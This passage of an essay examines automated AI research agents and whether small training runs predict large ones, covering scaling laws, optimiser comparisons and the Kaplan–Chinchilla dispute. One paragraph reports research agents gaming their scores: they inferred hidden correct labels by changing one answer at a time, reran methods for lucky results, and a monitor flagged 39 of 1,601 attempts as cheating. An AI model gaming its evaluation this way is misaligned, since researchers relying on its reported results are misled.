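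Autoresearch normally runs its trials on a smaller model than the one that has to match GPT-2, so the saving suggests that at least some of the changes carried over to the larger model, but not how many failed to. Both models are also much smaller than frontier models. Matching GPT-2 takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of the compute in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

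Anthropic's experiments gave agents a harder problem and tested one of the results on a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

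(result − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000 for computing and model use. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and shared their findings on a common forum. They made much faster progress when each began from a different vague suggestion. Without the suggestions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

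The best method also worked on two kinds of task the agents had not used in their search. Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports scores of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues tested one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues report that it scored 0.78 in the original search. It is therefore unknown whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked on Sonnet 4.

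Wen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the failure. The method corrects doubtful labels using the strong model's preferences between two answers. On the production data those preferences were very weak, so the method had little to correct the labels with. The team suspects that a better way of asking the model would have drawn out stronger preferences. The score from the original search did not show that the method depended on them, but anyone who knew how it worked could have measured the preferences first, without training anything.

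A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success with transfer. It used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each trial trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. For every behaviour, the selected method still helped on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but a developer who tunes at 1/100 of full size needs results to hold across a 100-fold increase.

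The agents mostly refined published techniques. In the work on flattery, 98% of their proposals were to train the model on its own non-flattering answers, a published method.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 search directly on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without most of its usual alignment training. The agent could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. The post-training runs were short enough for the agent to test solutions directly on this model, so it didn't need results to transfer from a small one. But it was optimising against the same audit that measured its success, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

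### A score that can survive the search

All these methods need a score that takes little compute, because they calculate it many times. Karpathy, as quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks agents can work on any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate" or that has a substitute requiring less compute, such as the result of training a smaller network. The score must also still measure what it was meant to measure while a program optimizes it.

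Noise alone can inflate the best score in a search. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has some random error, the best score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison between agents and people, since the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150. The remedy is to test the winner again on something that wasn't used to choose it. Chen and colleagues used a separate benchmark, and the Lion researchers used larger tasks.

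Agents can also exploit the scoring. In the first Anthropic experiment, some changed one answer at a time and watched whether the overall score rose, which let them work out the hidden correct labels. Others trained models from many random starting values and kept the one that happened to score highest. In the follow-up, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a higher score. A stronger search therefore needs a better scoring method, which for training choices often means a larger and more expensive test.

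### Fewer trials or less labour

Agents reduce the labour in each trial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how much research work the company's agents complete without help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

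The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 35% of assignments to launch one. Researchers credited people with all the central pretraining ideas in GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with the company's coding agent.

Cheaper labour matters far more for small trials than for large ones. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If a half-hour trial on one chip costs $2 and needs an hour of attention, using an agent cuts the total from $152 to $6, making the trial about 25 times cheaper. If the trial costs $5 million, the same $146 saving is about 0.003% of the price.

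Large-scale search would be affordable only if agents could reach good results in fewer trials, and there are some signs that they can. Wen and colleagues describe an idea that fails because the gradients become too large. An evolutionary search may abandon the whole approach after a bad score, whereas an agent can find the cause in the training logs, correct a setting and run the idea again. Their agents also designed cheap experiments to check an assumption before committing to a full run. These observations come from development work that the team did not validate at full scale.

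Prior knowledge also seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review in one test, the share of the safety gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though each figure comes from a single run.

An agent that traces a failure to exploding gradients and then fixes the setting responsible is using an explanation in the original argument's sense. Agents can save labour as well as reduce the number of trials, and much of the reduction in trials may come from explanations like this one, which they find or apply during a search.

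## Why the best choice at small scale can be wrong at large scale

Imbue's text filter performed best in a search over small models but did not improve larger ones. How often this happens depends on how the benefit of a training choice changes with compute.

### Gains that depend on compute

Researchers usually express the benefit of a change as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same result. If a new method needs half the compute of the old one to reach the same loss, its gain is 2×. Most estimates of progress treat this factor as constant. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the pace of progress from test scores, makes this assumption because there was too little data to test it.

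Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, make the gain a function of compute instead. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with C ÷ f(C). A change is a scale-dependent improvement if f(C) grows or shrinks as C grows. The simplest case is a power of compute:

f(C) = f₀ × (C ÷ C₀)^γ

Here f₀ is the gain at a reference compute C₀, and the exponent γ sets how fast it changes.

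Suppose a change makes training 1.1× as compute-efficient at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and this gain grows as compute to the power 0.1. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP multiplies the gain by (10⁸)^0.1, or 6.3, to about 6.9×. A developer using the change could match a $225 million run for about $32 million.

A search at 10¹⁸ FLOP would probably reject a change whose true gain at that scale is 1.1×. Suppose each measured gain has a standard error of 10%. About one useless change in six would then measure 1.1× or better by chance, so a program testing hundreds of changes needs a stricter threshold. A threshold of 1.2× would reject about 98% of the useless changes, but it would also reject the change with the real 1.1× gain about five times in six.

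Errors of that size are easy to make. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can mean a 40% difference in compute, as Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. A slightly wrong learning rate can change the loss by 0.5%, which at the same ratio puts the estimated gain off by 10%.

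The table compares this change with two other invented ones, one with a constant gain of 1.3× and one whose gain starts higher but has an exponent of −0.05.

| Change | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 0.69× | 1.1× | 2.8× | 6.9× |
| Constant | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Shrinking | 2.0× | 1.6× | 1.0× | 0.64× |

In a search at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the change whose benefit shrinks with scale would rank first and the change whose benefit grows would rank last. At 10²⁶ FLOP the order is reversed, and the change that ranked first at small scale makes training less efficient.

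A new method's gain grows with scale when its scaling law is steeper than the old method's. If the loss above an irreducible floor falls as C^(−α) for the old method and as C^(−α′) for the new one, setting the two losses equal and solving for compute gives γ = 1 − α ÷ α′. Raising the exponent from 0.09 to 0.10 is enough to produce the growing change in the table.

### Where past gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an estimate that language model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues had inferred that figure from hundreds of published models, without working out which changes produced the gain.

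The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replaced one component of a modern model with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The model was a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. No single component reduced the compute needed by as much as 2×. Moving normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, from after each layer's computation to before it reduced compute by 1.87×. The AdamW optimizer reduced it by 1.67× compared with plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44×, and a newer activation function by 1.17×. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

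The gains also overlapped. Reverting four components at once reduced the gain by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.55. All the changes together, including the transformer, gave a 7.9× gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, brought the total to about 76×, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

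Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers of about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate separately for each family. They then fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. By the formula above, γ is about 0.28, so the transformer's lead nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The lead was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. They estimated that it was about 77× at the compute levels of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

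Most other changes behaved differently. AdamW's lead over plain gradient descent stayed about the same at every size. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, which the researchers regard as practically equal to the modern 0.093. But if even that small gap is real and persists, it would multiply a gain by about 2.2 over eight orders of magnitude.

They then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to early transformers gives a gain of 352×. Switching from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling law, which balances model size and data better, gives another 3.7×, and the constant gains give 2.6×, for a total of about 3,360×. Because the gains multiply, the researchers divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, and the two scale-dependent changes get 88% of it. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations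 might give a gain of only about 20×.

Whether a method's gain grows with scale also depends on what it is compared with. The gain of a mixture-of-experts transformer over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year as compute budgets grow, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2× under their assumptions. A developer choosing between two new methods therefore learns little from knowing that each one's gain over an old method grows with scale.

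### How far to trust the reconstruction

The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, so the 2023 figures depend on lines extended over about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in slope change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

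The LSTM may also be a weak baseline. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search for settings at every size might narrow the gap. On the other hand, they may have underestimated the share of scale-dependent changes. They count mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute, with estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. The estimates differ widely, but either would raise the share.

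The evidence is thinnest for data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and they left their rough literature estimate, at most 3×, out of the 3,360× figure. Patel and Han (2026) tested data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined a representative open model recipe and a representative public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12.0× gain, and better recipes gave 3.7×.

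These results are consistent with the transformer's growing lead, since every recipe in the comparison was already a transformer. But they mean that the 88% is a share of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, not of all progress. Patel and Han also warn that runs this small probably miss gains that depend on scale, and that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare for poor text.

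### Gains that shrink

A more familiar problem is a change that looks good in small trials but whose benefit fades at larger scale. The best-studied examples are learning rules, or optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives, several of which earlier papers had credited with a twofold speedup. One of them was Muon, which treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and evens out its strength across directions, whereas AdamW rescales each parameter separately.

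They trained models of four sizes, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. For each optimiser, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated the process until nothing improved. This was too expensive at 1.2 billion parameters, so they fitted a formula to the best settings of the smaller models and used it to predict the settings for that size.

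Much of the speedup claimed for other optimisers came from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many earlier comparisons used a recipe borrowed from GPT-3, and changing only its learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train about twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser achieved more than a 1.4× speedup. For the best optimisers, the speedup fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved scores on downstream tests. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

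More data had the opposite effect from more parameters. At a fixed model size, the lead of Muon and its relatives grew with the number of tokens, though Muon itself eventually fell behind two of those relatives. Whether a gain grows or shrinks with scale may therefore depend on whether a developer uses the added compute for more data or more parameters. Lion, which Google's automated search produced, fell further behind AdamW as models got larger.

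Imperfect tuning may partly explain the shrinkage. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon kept a lead of about 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when they tuned its learning rate and weight decay correctly for each width. With settings that suit AdamW, the lead at the largest size dropped below 1.1×. Wen, Hall and colleagues had checked their forecast settings with a full sweep at 1.2 billion parameters, but only for AdamW. If Muon's settings were slightly off at that size, its lead would appear to shrink even if the method scaled well.

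*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, supports the same conclusion. It traces the problem to weight decay, which indirectly controls how fast the direction of each weight matrix changes. When the researchers instead held the size of the weights and of each update constant, Muon trained 20% to 30% faster than the AdamW baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, compared with about 10% faster with ordinary weight decay.

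Results from larger runs are also hard to reconcile with the forecast that Muon's advantage disappears. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token, trained on a trillion tokens. But Muon used twice AdamW's batch size. The run also had about 125 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 in the forecast, and the higher ratio favours Muon.

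Poor tuning can hide the fact that a benefit grows with model size, or make it seem to grow when it doesn't. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a variant of Muon whose reported benefit shrank as models got larger. Tuning ordinary Muon removed almost all of that benefit, but the small remainder grew with model size. The largest model had only 15 million active parameters and the trend rests on three points, so the result is more a warning about method than evidence about frontier runs. A lead that survives pretraining may also disappear after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, AdamW outperforms Muon after fine-tuning.

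### Leaving the path that scales

Mistakes of this kind can add up. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that a team never knows whether a trend from small runs will hold, and that some things that help small models hurt large ones. He said a team that keeps improving efficiency only at small scale may have moved away from the methods that eventually scale. This is one reason to keep paying for large runs during research. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has made a similar remark about ideas that look good only at small scale.

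A team might not notice that its changes become harmful at larger scales. Suppose it adopts ten changes, each of which multiplies compute efficiency by 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the multiplier scaling as compute to the power −0.02. Each multiplier shrinks by less than 5% for every tenfold increase in compute, which is well within the noise of most trials. If the effects multiply, the ten changes together look like a gain of 2.6× at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would need about fifteen times as much compute as it would without them.

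Real changes overlap, as the ablations showed, so the damage would probably be smaller. But a search that selects on small-scale results still systematically favours changes that suit small models. A person tuning by hand at the same model size would make the same mistake more slowly.

### Whether small runs can reveal a growing gain

Josephson draws a stronger conclusion from history, that access to compute limits research as well as training. He divides advances into compute-independent ones, whose benefits appear at small scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until compute is high. Three compute-independent advances together gained about 3.5× on his small test model. He estimates the transformer's gain at 10× to 50× at large scale, and suggests that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. He argues that finding and validating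 such advances takes a great deal of compute.

However, researchers developed his three main examples, the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, on runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. At the H800 prices used earlier, such a run costs about $22. Even with models of a few million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9× lead for the transformer over its predecessor. That lead grows with compute, but small runs were enough to detect it.

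Multi-query attention is an even weaker example. It saves memory when the model generates text by having all the heads in an attention layer share one set of stored keys and values. Josephson found that it gave no gain in training, but it wasn't designed to give one. A researcher can calculate by hand how much memory it will save in a large model. If 64 heads share one set, the model stores a sixty-fourth as much as it would if each head had its own.

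Josephson gives a partial answer by noting that a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP, which counts as small today, was not small in 2017. If compute budgets have grown 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the equivalent run today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost roughly $7 million. But a model's behaviour depends on its actual size, so its size relative to the industry's budget matters only if researchers have already found most of the advances visible at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

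Josephson's evidence bears mainly on whether a gain grows with compute, which is a separate question from whether small runs can show that it will grow. For the growing change in the table, small runs can show this if they are considered together. Suppose a developer measures the change at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, again with a standard error of 10%. The true gains are 0.69×, 0.87× and 1.1×, so no single result would lead anyone to adopt the change. Yet a straight line through the logarithms of three such measurements gives, on average, the right exponent of 0.10, with a standard error of 0.03. Extending the line to 10²⁶ FLOP gives a forecast gain of 6.9×, with a range of about 3.7× to 13× at one standard error. The three comparisons cost about $5 in compute. A search could therefore find this change by testing at all three sizes, but would miss it by testing at only one of them.

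Extrapolating from small runs works only if the gain follows the same power law over the next eight orders of magnitude of compute, and not every gain does. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain from better balancing model size and data. It gives about 2.6× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost no gain near 10¹⁹, and 3.7× at 1.3 × 10²². A developer who fitted a line to the small runs would have concluded that the gain was disappearing.

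Some changes that help large runs show no trend in small ones. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on model recipes has gone into making large runs possible, for example by preventing exploding gradients or memory shortages. If a small model never has the problem, fixing it gains nothing at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP, even when measured carefully. A developer then has to see the failure in a larger run or understand its cause well enough to expect it.

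Nobody can tell from the history of published advances how common such changes are. The transformer and the advances that accompanied it are famous because they brought large gains, which are the easiest to notice in a small trial. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may hurt small models and help large ones. If researchers have already tried some of these on small models and dropped them, they usually wouldn't have published the result.

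## Predicting a large run from small ones

One small trial can rank two training methods wrongly, but a scaling law fitted to trials of several sizes may predict how each method will perform at a larger scale. If those predictions are accurate enough, premise 3 of the argument for explanation fails, because developers can use small runs to choose between options for a large one without knowing why one option is better.

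### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted one formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A ÷ N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B ÷ D^β is the extra loss due to limited data. With the fitted values, the formula becomes

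L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

A program finds these five numbers by starting from many initial guesses and adjusting each until the predicted losses match the measured ones as closely as possible. Hoffmann and colleagues used a penalty that limits the influence of outliers. When they let outliers count for more, the curve followed the smallest runs too closely and predicted larger runs badly.

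The formula also gives the best way to divide a budget. Compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a developer can double the model only by halving the data. The loss is lowest when

αA ÷ N^α = βB ÷ D^β

At that point, 1% more parameters would help as much as 1% more data. The best model size therefore grows as compute to the power β ÷ (α + β), and the loss above the floor shrinks as compute to the power −αβ ÷ (α + β). With the fitted values of α and β, the second exponent is about −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss above the floor.

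To compare two training methods, a developer trains models of several sizes with each, tunes the settings at every size, and fits a separate curve to each method's best results. The curves give the loss each method should reach at the planned budget, or the compute each needs for the same loss. Choosing between methods requires very precise forecasts, and a forecast good enough for planning a run can be too rough. For a model like Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the formula implies that 10% less compute raises the loss by only about 0.004, or 0.2%.

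### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Two studies of how to divide compute between parameters and data reached different answers, and developers followed the wrong one for about two years. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with a thousand times more compute should make the model about 155 times larger but use only 6.5 times more data. Developers built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

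Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for several lengths and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and found the size with the lowest loss. Third, they used the formula above. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With a thousand times as much compute, each should be about 32 times as large.

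They tested this by training Chinchilla with roughly the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters. Putting both models into the formula shows what was wrong with Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
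| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It also costs much less to run. Two other changes may account for some of the gain. Chinchilla used AdamW instead of Adam and stored its parameters more precisely during training, and together these changes helped in tests on a smaller model. But the formula had predicted a better result from the change in size and data alone.

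By the same formula, a model of 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens would match Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute. Using four times the necessary compute on a $500 million run would waste $375 million.

Many developers now deliberately exceed the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more data than is optimal because such models are cheap to run. This doesn't conflict with the scaling law, because the aim is to lower serving costs.

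### How small runs gave the wrong exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for most of their runs. When they read off the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was worse than a shorter schedule would have given.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found it mostly wrong. They reproduced the Kaplan result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one choice at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size on one of their two datasets.

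| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

(Kaplan and colleagues had themselves obtained 0.88 before they corrected for batch size, which brought it down to 0.73.)

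The last layer turns the model's internal signals into a prediction for every token in the vocabulary. It takes up little of a large model's compute but most of a very small one's, so leaving it out understates the compute small models use. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 3,000 steps for every model, and some small models reached their best point before it ended. The batch size was also fixed, at about half a million tokens, so the smallest models had only a few hundred updates.

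All of these choices distort results mainly for the smallest runs, and errors at either end of a fitted line change its slope the most. Suppose a researcher estimates the best model size at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, fits a straight line to the logarithms, and extends it to 10²⁶. If the estimate at 10¹⁶ is 10% too low, the forecast at 10²⁶ will be about 55% too high.

In the reproduction by Porian and colleagues, the line with the wrong exponent explained 99.9% of the variation in the data, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the error. Comparing the two recipes directly at small scale would not have helped much either, because they are about equally efficient in the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, according to the formula of Gundlach and colleagues described earlier.

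This history supports premise 3, since a whole field drew the wrong conclusion about an expensive choice from small runs. However, small scale was not the only cause, because Porian and colleagues obtained the Chinchilla exponent from runs about as small as the original ones. At the H800 prices used earlier, their scaling experiment would cost about $350 and the tuning sweep another $460. They knew which answer they were looking for, which makes it easier to decide when to stop correcting. But the loss followed a predictable curve only after they tuned the settings, and a further run at higher compute fell on that curve. A researcher could make the same check without knowing the answer.

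DeepMind corrected the error in 2022 by training larger models and measuring the result. Its researchers made the right recommendation, but their explanation for the disagreement was largely wrong, and nobody explained the error properly until 2024. In this case, a better fit was enough to improve large models without a correct explanation.

### Tuning the small models

Lourie and colleagues argue that small trials mislead mainly because of poor tuning. To support this, they fitted the formula to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its forecasts on models of up to 268 million. At each size they randomly drew hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and kept the best result for each amount of data.

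With 4 settings per size, the results showed no scaling law. With 16 they were too noisy to fit reliably, and with 64 a law was visible but its forecasts were imprecise. The team got an accurate law only with 256 settings. When they used all their runs, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.004 bits per character. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also made the forecasts much better, while how they counted parameters made little difference.

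By the earlier cost formula, testing 256 settings at each of the four small sizes would cost roughly $350, though the real bill would be higher because tiny models use chips inefficiently. Few researchers tune this thoroughly, but the cost is trivial for a frontier developer.

Larger models need less tuning. As noted earlier, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, and 28.1% did at 134 million. A developer needs 37 random trials at the smaller size and 10 at the larger for a 95% chance of finding such a setting.

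This weakens premise 1, because the number of trials falls as models grow. But search at full size still takes too much compute. Each trial at 134 million parameters uses about 1,000 times as much compute as one at 4 million, so the 10 trials use about 280 times as much as the 37. In practice, a developer can search thoroughly at small sizes, where trials take little compute, and then expect the large model to tolerate slightly wrong settings.

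How much error is tolerable depends on the margin, and 0.1 bits per character is a wide margin. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Gopher on 19 collections of text, and on 17 of them Chinchilla led by less than 0.1 bits per byte, which is nearly the same as bits per character for English. A setting could therefore count as good by this standard and still worsen a model's predictions more than Gopher's badly chosen size did.

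Lourie and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a narrower margin. Near the best settings, the loss rises like the sides of a bowl, and only a few directions matter. With γ such directions, the share of settings within a margin ε of the best is proportional to ε^(γ/2). They estimate that γ falls from about 2 in their small models to about 1 in larger ones. Cutting the margin from 0.1 to 0.01 then reduces the share tenfold at 4 million parameters, from 7.9% to 0.79%, but only about threefold at 134 million, from 28.1% to 8.9%. The number of trials needed rises to 378 for the smaller model and 33 for the larger one.

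These figures ignore random variation between runs, which would matter at such a narrow margin. But they strengthen the case for tuning small models. A developer who tries thirty settings on a tiny model will usually miss the best 1% and may reject a good training method because its settings were wrong.

### Forecasts that depend on the floor

Lourie and colleagues forecast across an eightfold increase in parameters, or about 64 times the compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use several million times as much compute as their largest model. To test longer extrapolations, they fitted the formula to separate samples of their small runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of the floor E differed greatly.

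An invented example shows why. Take two curves that relate loss to compute C:

- Curve X: L = 1.70 + 1.30 × (C ÷ 10¹⁸)^(−0.100)
- Curve Y: L = 1.50 + 1.50 × (C ÷ 10¹⁸)^(−0.089)

| Compute | Curve X | Curve Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 3.760 | 3.760 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.337 | 3.341 |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.906 | 1.791 |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.005 in loss over the range of the small runs, so those runs could hardly distinguish them. But at 10²⁶ FLOP the curves are 0.115 apart, and a model following curve X would need more than 3,000 times as much compute to reach the loss that curve Y predicts there. If the curves were fits to two training methods, the developer would have no good reason to prefer Y, because a small measurement error could have produced the whole difference.

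One remedy is to assume that both methods have the same floor. This is reasonable if they train on the same text and the floor reflects only how unpredictable that text is. But the assumption can determine which method looks better. When Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, the design that was behind appeared to overtake the other eventually if each curve had its own floor, but not if they shared one. They put more trust in comparisons close to the data and recommend looking at several kinds of evidence, such as whether a method becomes easier to tune as it is scaled up.

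Forecasts from the same experiments can disagree. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated how many tokens a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on, and got 21 trillion from their training curves but 94 trillion from their formula. They also noticed that the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly, so a line fitted to their smallest runs gives a different forecast from one fitted to their largest.

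OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models, which shows that a careful team can extrapolate a long way for a single training recipe. Choosing between recipes is harder, because the developer needs the difference between two forecasts and both contain errors.

### From loss to abilities

Developers care about loss because it usually indicates something about what a model can do. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to equal loss have about equal abilities, even when they differ in size, settings or architecture. They found the same pattern on several simple tasks. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore choose the method with the better loss curve without predicting any particular ability. If the data changes, equal loss no longer implies equal ability, and the curves are much less useful for predicting which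 model will be better.

Predicting an ability is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results from 46 tests of language models and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them (39%). On others, performance was very noisy, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse as the models improved. On some, it stayed near chance and then jumped, which no line through the earlier results could have predicted.

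Some of this irregularity may come from the tests themselves. One test of common sense gave an erratic curve in one research project and a clean one in another, where details such as the number of answer choices differed. A reading test showed no trend in one project because all the models had similar losses, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses. The three researchers think better measurement might solve part of the problem. They drew on only two projects, so 39% is not a general rate.

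These failures weaken the case for search less than they might seem to. A developer can use loss to compare two optimisers on the same text. But a developer often can't find out from small models whether a planned model will be able to do a particular task, including a dangerous one.

### Loss curves that coincide

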